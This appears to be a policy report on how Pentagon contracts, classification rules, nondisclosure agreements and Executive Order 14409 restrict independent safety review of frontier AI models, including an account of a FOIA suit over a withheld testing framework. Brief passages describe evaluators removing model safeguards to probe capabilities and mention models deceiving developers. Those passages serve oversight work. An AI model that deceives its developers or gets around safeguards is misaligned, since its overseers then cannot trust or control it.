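# Defense Secrecy and Outside Safety Scrutiny of Frontier AI Models

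## How defense work makes facts about an AI model secret

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A few companies build these models, and since 2025 most of the leading American ones have also worked for the US Department of Defense, which wants AI for paperwork, logistics, intelligence and combat. This work brings a commercial product under secrecy rules the government designed for weapons, codes and spies. Some facts about how the product behaves become classified, and only people with a security clearance may learn them. A clearance is the government's finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Other facts stay unclassified, but a contract term forbids the developer to release them.

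Outside scrutiny is examination of a model or its developer by people who do not answer to the developer or to the agency that buys or tests the model. Several kinds of people do this or similar work, and they need different things.

Contract evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models by agreement with the developer, often before release. They need deeper access than a paying customer gets. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a paper by the British government's AI Security Institute from before February 2025, explains why. To find the upper limit of what a model can do, the institute's testers retrain it on particular tasks, attach software tools to it and break through the safeguards that stop ordinary users. Quick automated tests take a few days, while a full round with domain experts and human trials can take several weeks.

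The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, can use secret knowledge about threats when they design tests, an advantage private evaluators lack. Both are separate from the developer, but CAISI is part of the government that buys the models, so its work is not outside scrutiny in the strict sense. The government also decides how much of CAISI's work the public can read.

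Academics mostly study the version of a model that anyone can use. This limits how deeply they can study it but leaves them free to publish, and findings that other researchers cannot read or repeat have little scientific value. State regulators need documents and staff who may lawfully answer questions about them. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety documents. Journalists depend on employees who will talk and on records released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law that lets anyone request government documents. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that reporters obtained through FOIA and then a lawsuit.

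Most of the leading American developers now have defense ties. In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). On May 1, 2026 it named eight companies with agreements to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Department of War, as a 2025 executive order renamed the Defense Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Anthropic was not on the list. It had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified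 work had moved to other companies' models by September 2026 (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A judge in California ruled against the Pentagon in August, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

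### What officials may classify

Classified information is information that the government has formally marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its disclosure could damage national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for classification. It was still in force in July 2026, when the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, the continuously updated online edition of the government's rules for contractors, cited it among its legal authorities.

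The White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces the order. It lets an official classify a piece of information for the first time, an act known as original classification, only if four conditions hold together:

- The official has original classification authority, which comes from the President, the Vice President or a chain of written delegation.
- The United States government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
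- The information belongs to one of eight listed subjects. Those most likely to cover an AI model are military plans and operations, intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems relating to national security.
- The official judges that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

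The classification level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order has no scale for telling these apart, so the official must judge. An official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and if there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, the official must leave it unclassified.

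The ownership condition matters most for a commercial product because it keeps most privately made knowledge out of the classification system. "Control" here means the authority of the agency where information originated to regulate access to it, so an agency does not gain control of a company's research merely by taking an interest in it.

Officials may not classify anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person, organization or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. These rules forbid classifying a bad test score because it would embarrass the vendor or the office that chose the vendor, but the ban is hard to enforce. It depends on the official's motive, which an outsider cannot see, and only people who already have authorized access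 to the information can use the order's procedure for challenging a marking. Everyone else has to ask for a declassification review or file a FOIA request. Agencies may withhold properly classified records from FOIA requesters, and FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* ties that exemption to the same four conditions. An agency can even classify a record after someone has requested it, if its head or deputy head, or the senior official in charge of classification, takes part in the decision document by document.

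Much of the day-to-day marking is derivative classification, which requires no original classification authority. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarizes classified material, or who follows a classification guide, carries the existing marking over to the new document. If a guide for a military AI program lists the model's error rate on a certain kind of targeting task as Secret, every contractor employee who later writes down such a rate marks it Secret, and nobody reconsiders whether that particular number would harm anyone. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal something that meets the standard for classification. This could matter a good deal for AI evaluation, since test results that are harmless individually may together show where a system fails.

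Parts of the order favor openness. Authors must mark which portions of a document are classified, and where the secret part is small, they should move it to a separate addendum whenever practicable so that the rest can circulate. A test report on a model could therefore present its method and general findings openly and keep the classified details in an addendum. How often officials classify more than they need to is disputed. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon began a pilot in October 2026 that uses AI to manage classification, and that its memo on the subject referred to "dysfunction" from outdated procedures.

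If the official who classifies a safety finding about a language model cannot set an earlier date for declassification, the finding stays classified for ten years, and it can stay classified for up to twenty-five. Even after ten years, it would be mainly of historical interest and of little use to outside reviewers.

### Clearances, need to know and the promise not to tell

Companies handle classified information under a federal rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which codified the rule, applies it to classified information "disclosed to or developed by contractors". The word "developed" means that a company's own staff can create classified information while doing the work.

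The company first needs a facility clearance, a finding that an organization may hold classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company on the ground that it needs access for official work. An evaluation nonprofit that wants to check a military model out of public concern has no official need for access until an agency gives it one. Foreign ownership can make clearance harder. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, explained when it revised its procedures that some material, including nuclear weapons data, communications security material and compartmented intelligence, needs the consent of the agency that controls it.

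Under the rule in the eCFR, a senior manager at a cleared company must stay fully informed of the facility's classified operations and cannot delegate that accountability, while a facility security officer manages daily protection. Companies that store classified material must also have a system to deter and detect its unauthorized removal. An evaluator who usually takes test logs back to the office would have to analyze classified logs on site.

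The eCFR defines an authorized person as someone whom the government has found eligible for access to classified information, who has signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and who has a need to know, meaning that their official duties require the particular item. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens are eligible, and this rule alone excludes many AI researchers.

A Top Secret clearance does not give its holder access to every Top Secret file, because access also requires a need to know. For example, a researcher cleared to study a model's cyber skills has no right to see how analysts use the same model to sort intercepted messages. Executive Order 13526 allows agencies to waive need to know for historians and certain former senior officials, but it has no similar waiver for safety researchers.

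The rule also limits what developers learn about their own products. A cleared company's senior manager must know about the company's classified operations, but this requirement does not extend to the customer's missions. Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept. If a developer's chief executive cannot trace the model's part in such an event, an auditor hired by the developer will not be able to either.

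The nondisclosure agreement is usually Standard Form 312, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2009) prescribes. The signer promises not to disclose classified information to any unauthorized person, and to check with an official first when unsure whether something is classified. A signer who breaks the agreement can lose their clearance, forfeit any money earned from the disclosure, and be imprisoned under criminal law. The agreement binds the signer for life unless the government releases them in writing. It still allows disclosure through some protected channels, such as reports to an inspector general or to Congress, but not to the public.

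Prepublication review requires an author to show a text to the government before publishing it. This duty comes mainly from agreements that people sign to get access to compartmented intelligence or when they join an intelligence agency. Standard Form 312 does not by itself impose it on everything a signer writes. The Supreme Court upheld a prepublication agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review, and the government took the profits even though it did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. The procedures for contesting a classification under Executive Order 13526, which include protection against retribution, do not cover documents submitted for prepublication review.

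Part 117 forbids contractors to release any information about a classified contract to the public, including unclassified information, without prior review. A safety researcher at an AI company who works on such a contract would have to get a conference talk about it cleared, even if the talk contained nothing classified.

### Restrictions on unclassified information

Much defense work is done outside classified networks but is still subject to restrictions. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information that law or government policy restricts from release. It includes technical data with military uses, export-controlled information and companies' confidential business information. Contractors who hold such data for the Pentagon must meet security standards and limit who sees it. They cannot hand over a marked document on request, but the marking does not determine whether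 a journalist can get it under FOIA, which has its own exemptions.

The Pentagon's cloud rules follow the same divisions. Impact Level 5 is the highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 is for information up to Secret, and the department calls networks above that Level 7. The eight agreements of May 2026 cover Levels 6 and 7.

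Standard contract language can also keep unclassified information secret. The usual disclosure clause is 252.204-7000 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the federal purchasing rules. The 2016 version bars the contractor from releasing unclassified information about any part of the contract or a related program to anyone outside its own organization, unless the contracting officer has approved the release in writing, the information is already public, or the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release and identify the specific information. Contractors must also put a similar term in their subcontracts, so an evaluator who joins the project as a subcontractor is bound by a similar restriction.

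The clause applies without any finding that disclosure would damage national security or cause other harm. The ban on using secrecy to hide embarrassment does not apply, because that ban is part of the classification order. For a reviewer who wants to know how a military chatbot performs on routine staff work, this ordinary contract term may be a bigger obstacle than classification.

It is harder to say whether this rule binds the frontier developers. OpenAI's 2025 award, at least, was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement for prototypes that the usual purchasing rules do not automatically govern. The parties to such agreements negotiate their own disclosure terms, which the public has seen only in part. When the Pentagon released contract papers to The Intercept, it blacked out descriptions of new deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A developer with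 an awkward test result has good reason to favor corporate confidentiality, which protects its commercial interests.

### Two powers over private information

Everything so far depends on government ownership, a contract or a signature. Two older statutes do not.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even if the government did not fund it, when a defense agency concludes that publishing the patent application would harm national security. An order lasts a year, and agencies can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who violates it can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation if they comply. The act applies only when someone files a patent application, so it does not cover training methods that a developer keeps as trade secrets. It also does not cover a model's test results or observed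 behavior.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret without an official having to classify it, no matter who thought of it. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after others published similar material. Under the act's wording, a model's answer could apparently be Restricted Data if it described an undisclosed element of weapon design, even if a private tester asked the question on a private computer. No court appears to have ruled on this, but the possibility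 is a good reason for private evaluators to leave detailed nuclear testing to people whom the Energy Department has cleared.

### What a contract does and does not classify

A defense contract does not make the commercial model classified. The developer trained it with its own money for the general market, so the government does not own it and did not commission it. A license to use the model does not change that. The public version stays on sale, academics can still test it, and the developer can still publish the results of its own tests.

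A defense contract can create classified information connected with a model. A version that the developer fine-tunes for the Pentagon, meaning trains further on additional material, is produced for the government. If that material is classified, the new version has to be handled as classified too, because a model can reproduce pieces of the text it learned from. Officials can directly classify the model's uses, which are military operations or intelligence activities. Analysts' prompts and the answers they get will often be derivatively classified, meaning that their classification comes from the material they concern.

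Whether a test result can be classified depends on who ran the test and what material they used. A developer's score on its own questions belongs to the developer. If government testers run the same model against questions based on classified intelligence, the results are government information, which an official may classify. CAISI has agreements for this kind of testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Its staff test in classified environments and study versions with safeguards reduced or removed to see what the models can do without them. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up classified federal testing for models with strong cyber capabilities. These tests cover models that the public uses or soon will, so findings about a publicly available model can be secret.

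Classification therefore applies to a particular body of government information, and the same fact may be unclassified elsewhere. A graduate student who finds a dangerous flaw in the public version of a model can publish it, but an engineer who learned of the flaw from a classified report cannot confirm that the student is right. This remains true after the student publishes, because under Executive Order 13526 classified information is not automatically declassified when someone discloses the same or similar information without authority. Outside reviewers can thus rediscover a secret by repeating the work, but they cannot get the people who already know the answer to check it.

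It is less clear what counts as secret when a developer and the military work on a model together. In contract language published by The Intercept, the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" on military problems under all four of its 2025 agreements. If a developer's engineers see their model fail on a classified task, identify the general weakness behind the failure and correct it in the next commercial release, the correction may be private property while the reason for it is a government secret. Executive Order 13526 addresses part of this problem by requiring contractors who produce information that seems to need classification to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A cautious company will probably keep quiet about doubtful cases whatever the agency decides, because it risks little by staying silent and could lose its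 facility clearance if it disclosed something secret by mistake.

### From public release to a classified network

OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best documented example of defense work making facts about an AI model secret, because the company published an account of its Pentagon agreement and The Intercept later forced the release of part of the paperwork.

When OpenAI releases a new model to the public, it also publishes a system card, a document that describes its tests and the known risks. Anyone with an account can probe the model and publish the results. Official secrecy plays no part at this stage, but OpenAI keeps the training data and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its leading models as trade secrets. Outsiders therefore had incomplete information about OpenAI's models even before the Pentagon became a customer.

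Under the 2025 prototype agreement, OpenAI and the other three companies could receive the Pentagon's benchmark datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for future AI use. In return, they would brief the Pentagon on model performance and likely trends, and forecast the risks of their own coming models. Some of these briefings take place in classified settings. At this stage the commercial model is unchanged, but the public cannot see the military test questions, and may not be able to see the scores on them or the developer's candid view of what its next model could do wrong. An outside safety reviewer would want those forecasts more than almost anything else exchanged.

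ChatGPT Mil, a version for unclassified military work, joined the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal on August 31, 2026. It came after the classified agreement but is closer to the public product. The Pentagon built the portal for its more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and nobody else can use it. The developer can describe the military version in general terms, as the Pentagon did in a press release, but academics cannot test it or tell whether results from public ChatGPT apply to it. Even insiders are limited in how they can test it. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil offered no programming interface, which software uses to send questions to a model. Evaluators need one to run automated tests with thousands of questions, though the Pentagon's own testers may well have another way to run them.

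OpenAI's agreement for classified networks dates from February 27, 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) disclosed more than military suppliers usually do. In it, the company quoted contract language on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said that the model would run only in the cloud, that OpenAI would keep full control of the "safety stack" of filters and other protections around it, and that cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers would stay involved. OpenAI also expected to verify for itself that the Pentagon kept to the limits.

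Outsiders have almost no means of checking these statements. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the contract amendment of the same date. OpenAI staff with security clearances do the verifying, so the verifiers answer to the developer and have signed the government's nondisclosure agreement. Members of Congress have learned little more. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July that the department had given no details of the eight classified-network contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms and for the tests that the department uses to compare models, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

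A dispute over the wording of an OpenAI contract shows how little an outsider can establish. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated contract, among the released papers, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told the reporters hours later to disregard the confirmation. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. A separate sheet, dated February 6 and signed by both parties, recorded agreement to an expanded version of the contract under the same number.

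OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be right. A single unredacted page would settle what the parties signed. Finding out how often the deployed model refuses would instead take a few hours of testing, which only people inside the classified network can do. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

Once the military is using a model, secrecy also covers who asks it what, which missions it serves, how often it errs, and what happens when it does. The military copy may also come to differ from the public one. Constantin reported that a presidential memo of June 2026 requires vendors to get government approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that the armed forces depend on. A developer that fixes a flaw in its commercial model may therefore have to wait before fixing the military copy. Until it does, the public system card describes a model that the military is not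 running, and outsiders cannot tell how much the two models differ.

Secrecy can also keep failures seen in military use out of a company's public safety reports. Under the February amendment, OpenAI places its engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. An engineer there who sees the model fail in a new way has learned something about a classified system, and probably about the commercial one too, since both come from the same training. The engineer can report the failure through cleared channels, but telling the colleague who writes the public system card could be a crime if that colleague has no clearance.

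## The classified federal testing of frontier models since June 2026

The government also tests commercial models that the military may never use. Until June 2026, CAISI did most of this testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and published some of its results. Executive Order 14409 then gave the deciding role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's eavesdropping and codebreaking agency, and made the central test classified.

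### CAISI's agreements with five developers

On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, so it could now test the models of five developers. CAISI said it had since renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

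According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements cover tests before and after a model's public release. They also allow CAISI to test in classified settings and to study versions of models with weakened safeguards or none.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the new agreements, but even before June it had published only some of them. Some later accounts confuse completed evaluations with published ones. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, reports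 more than 40 published evaluations.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. A few weeks earlier, the White House had called off the signing of a previous version after technology leaders had gathered for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Officials had also considered a 90-day review period, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

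Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defense of government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3 contains the rules on testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks, 60 days to set up the system. They had to consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and the director of NIST. The section does not mention CAISI, the government's existing testing body, so CAISI had formal input only through the director of NIST, its parent agency.

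Section 3(a) of the order calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of scored tasks, which here might include finding an unknown flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. Even someone who runs every public hacking test on a new model cannot tell from the published rules whether the government will treat it as covered. California's SB 53 instead uses a published figure, more than 10^26 computing operations in training, which a developer can check against its own records.

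The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or its tendency to deceive its developer, does not affect whether Section 3 covers the model.

Under the same clause, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber agency and others from the Defense Department. Grammatically, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. Section 3(b) also lets a developer ask the government whether a particular model is covered, and the natural reading is that the NSA director decides that too. The order provides no appeal and does not require the director to publish decisions or the reasons for them.

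Under Section 3(a), the agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which is the section's only provision for outside access. A researcher without a clearance could receive only an unclassified version, and the agencies decide whether to write one.

**Early access.** Section 3(b) directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Getting the model early lets a partner such as a power company find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool.

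The order's 30 days end when a developer gives a model to trusted partners, which happens before public release. If a developer plans to do that on September 1, the government can have the model from August 2. The public launch may follow within days or after several months, because the order doesn't set how long the partners have the model before the public does. Many news reports instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, summarized the order as asking for previews before models reach the public.

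The published text does not give the government exclusive access either. A developer could apparently let a private evaluator such as METR test the same model during the same 30 days, unless the unpublished framework forbids it.

Government access is subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, among others. These terms protect the developer's trade secrets, which federal testers may see. They could also keep a test result private even if no official has classified it.

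Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. Officials keep any powers they hold under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves.

Three days after signing the order, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which concerns the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It also directs them to work with industry on the security of AI systems, which could include joint testing through the NSA's AI Security Center. The NSA therefore decides which models need special handling and is also among the agencies ordered to adopt the most advanced ones.

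### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story and described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. The Standing named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the pause. His letter cited press reports of it, probably because he had no official document.

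The halt did not stop testing. Developers went on submitting models, but the results largely stayed inside the government.

The Journal's sources tied the pause to carrying out the order, and the White House announced in early August that it had completed the main part of that work. But CAISI did not return to normal. In an August 13 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and asked about its leadership. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, had lost the top job in April after four days. Chris Fall, who announced the May agreements as the new director, had also left the post by August.

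Khanna's office published the letter's questions through the Democratic minority of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. One question cites reports that CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies. Another quotes a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and the British AI Security Institute that faulted the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. At least some of CAISI's findings were therefore still public in August, but this one concerned a foreign model and did not help the public judge the five American developers that had agreed to testing.

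### The June action against Anthropic's models

On June 12 the Commerce Department used a power outside the new order. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls (limits on what companies may send abroad or make available to foreign nationals), sent Anthropic a directive about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The fullest account is in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit later filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI records. According to the complaint, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the directive led to a worldwide suspension of public access, including for Americans. Protect Democracy alleges that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

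The complaint is one side's account, but the Congressional Research Service also supports its central claim, saying that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Access to Mythos 5 returned in stages, starting with about 100 organizations that government agencies had designated as "trusted partners." The government did not publish their names or the criteria for choosing them. On June 30, eighteen days after the directive, the bureau lifted all export controls on both models.

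This was the arrangement that Section 3(b) describes, in which selected organizations use a model before everyone else, but the voluntary framework did not yet exist. The government had imposed this arrangement using a compulsory power that the bar on licensing did not restrict.

OpenAI also released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, starting with selected users. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June the company privately agreed with the government to limit distribution of its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. The complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported in August that OpenAI had delayed its latest class of tools while the administration completed the framework.

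### A framework shown to companies

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete and had met the August 1 deadline. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In remarks to Axios quoted in the complaint, the official acknowledged that the material was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

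The next day, executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI went to Washington to review the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only companies that might take part would know the details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

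Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people who described it to journalists. Ramkumar's sources said that it asks for prerelease testing only of American models that are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights to itself, and that reach the state of the art in cybersecurity and hacking. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt. At the August 4 meeting, officials said they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

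Because of the exemption, the government's secret reviews cover only closed models, which academics know much less about than open-weight ones. Academics can study an open-weight model in depth because they can run it on their own machines and retrain it.

Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. SpaceX's xAI signed one of CAISI's May agreements, so a company could be open to CAISI's tests and still fall outside the new framework. The sources also warned that developers and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art.

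Participation is voluntary, but industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. Anthropic's experience in June supports their view.

Section 2(d) of the order also called for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would pool reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE, but did not identify the participating companies or the terms on which they had joined. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the project had shrunk by September to using an existing platform for reporting flaws. The firm also described a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would replace voluntary access with mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties.

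On October 4 President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Executive Order 14409, issued four months earlier, gives the task force no part in the testing, so the task force would need a later instruction to have any role in deciding which models are covered.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the complete text within twenty business days. The group also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

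The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not respond in time to the request for faster handling, and the science office asked for the request to be delivered another way. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal court in Washington, D.C., and asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up the release. It argued that the matter was urgent partly because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a rulebook released after a year of litigation would describe decisions long past.

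In a joint report to the court on September 15, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

The government answered on October 30 with a letter and a Vaughn index, which describes each document an agency is withholding and gives the legal grounds. Protect Democracy posted both. According to Bot Mutiny's review of them, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, but the government asserted in its letter that there was none.

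| Withheld records | Number and length | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1 record, 7 pages | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 1 record, 7 pages | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| Messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 28 records, 46 pages | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

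For the framework, the government invoked Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the material was unclassified. Officials may have classified the document after the request arrived, as the rules allow. The framework may already have contained classified passages, or the August official may have been wrong. The letter's wording does not show which explanation is correct. Bot Mutiny quotes its warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", a phrase that matches none of the three levels in the classification order.

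Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyber threats. Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government, including legal advice and internal deliberation. The government claimed it for the framework even though outside companies had already reviewed the text at a meeting, so a court may have to decide whether the privilege still applies.

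Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government claimed it for the 28 messages, saying that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. This explanation is the best public clue to who the partners are, and it suggests that officials chose them from the developers' existing customers. If so, an independent safety group not on those lists would be left out.

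The index's first message about trusted partners is from June 25, more than five weeks before the framework's deadline, and its last is from September 17. Officials were therefore approving organizations for early access before the framework was finished, and they continued afterward.

The government pointed to only one document on legal authority, the draft executive order of May 24. The draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Protect Democracy had asked for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, but the index lists no document described as such.

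The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. News coverage through early December 2026 did not report a court ruling on the exemptions. Until a judge rules or the government changes its mind, the public has only the framework's title, date and length, and what unnamed people have told reporters about its contents.

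## The case for keeping model details secret

The White House has not published a full defense of its decision to withhold the testing framework. The arguments for secrecy come instead from officials' speeches and orders, research on protecting AI models against theft, and writers who want the government to guard frontier development as closely as it guards weapons programs.

Sean Cairncross was the policy's most visible spokesman until he left the post of National Cyber Director in November 2026 (Otto, *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*, 2026). He argued mostly for speed and cooperation with companies, and seldom for secrecy itself. At the Black Hat security conference in August, he said officials wanted defenders to have the new technology quickly, but that "there are obviously specific security concerns" (CyberScoop, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to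 secure AI*, 2026). In September he described governments as "buying time" in the race between innovation and security (Starks, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, 2026). Several of the arguments below depend on that idea, because they require a fact to stay secret for months rather than decades.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He predicted that AI could do the work of human AI researchers by about 2027, and that the leading country would then gain a decisive military advantage. He thought the top companies had the security of ordinary technology startups. He wanted data centers disconnected from the internet and guarded like military bases, staff strictly vetted, and research done in rooms built for classified work. He believed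 only the government could provide all this.

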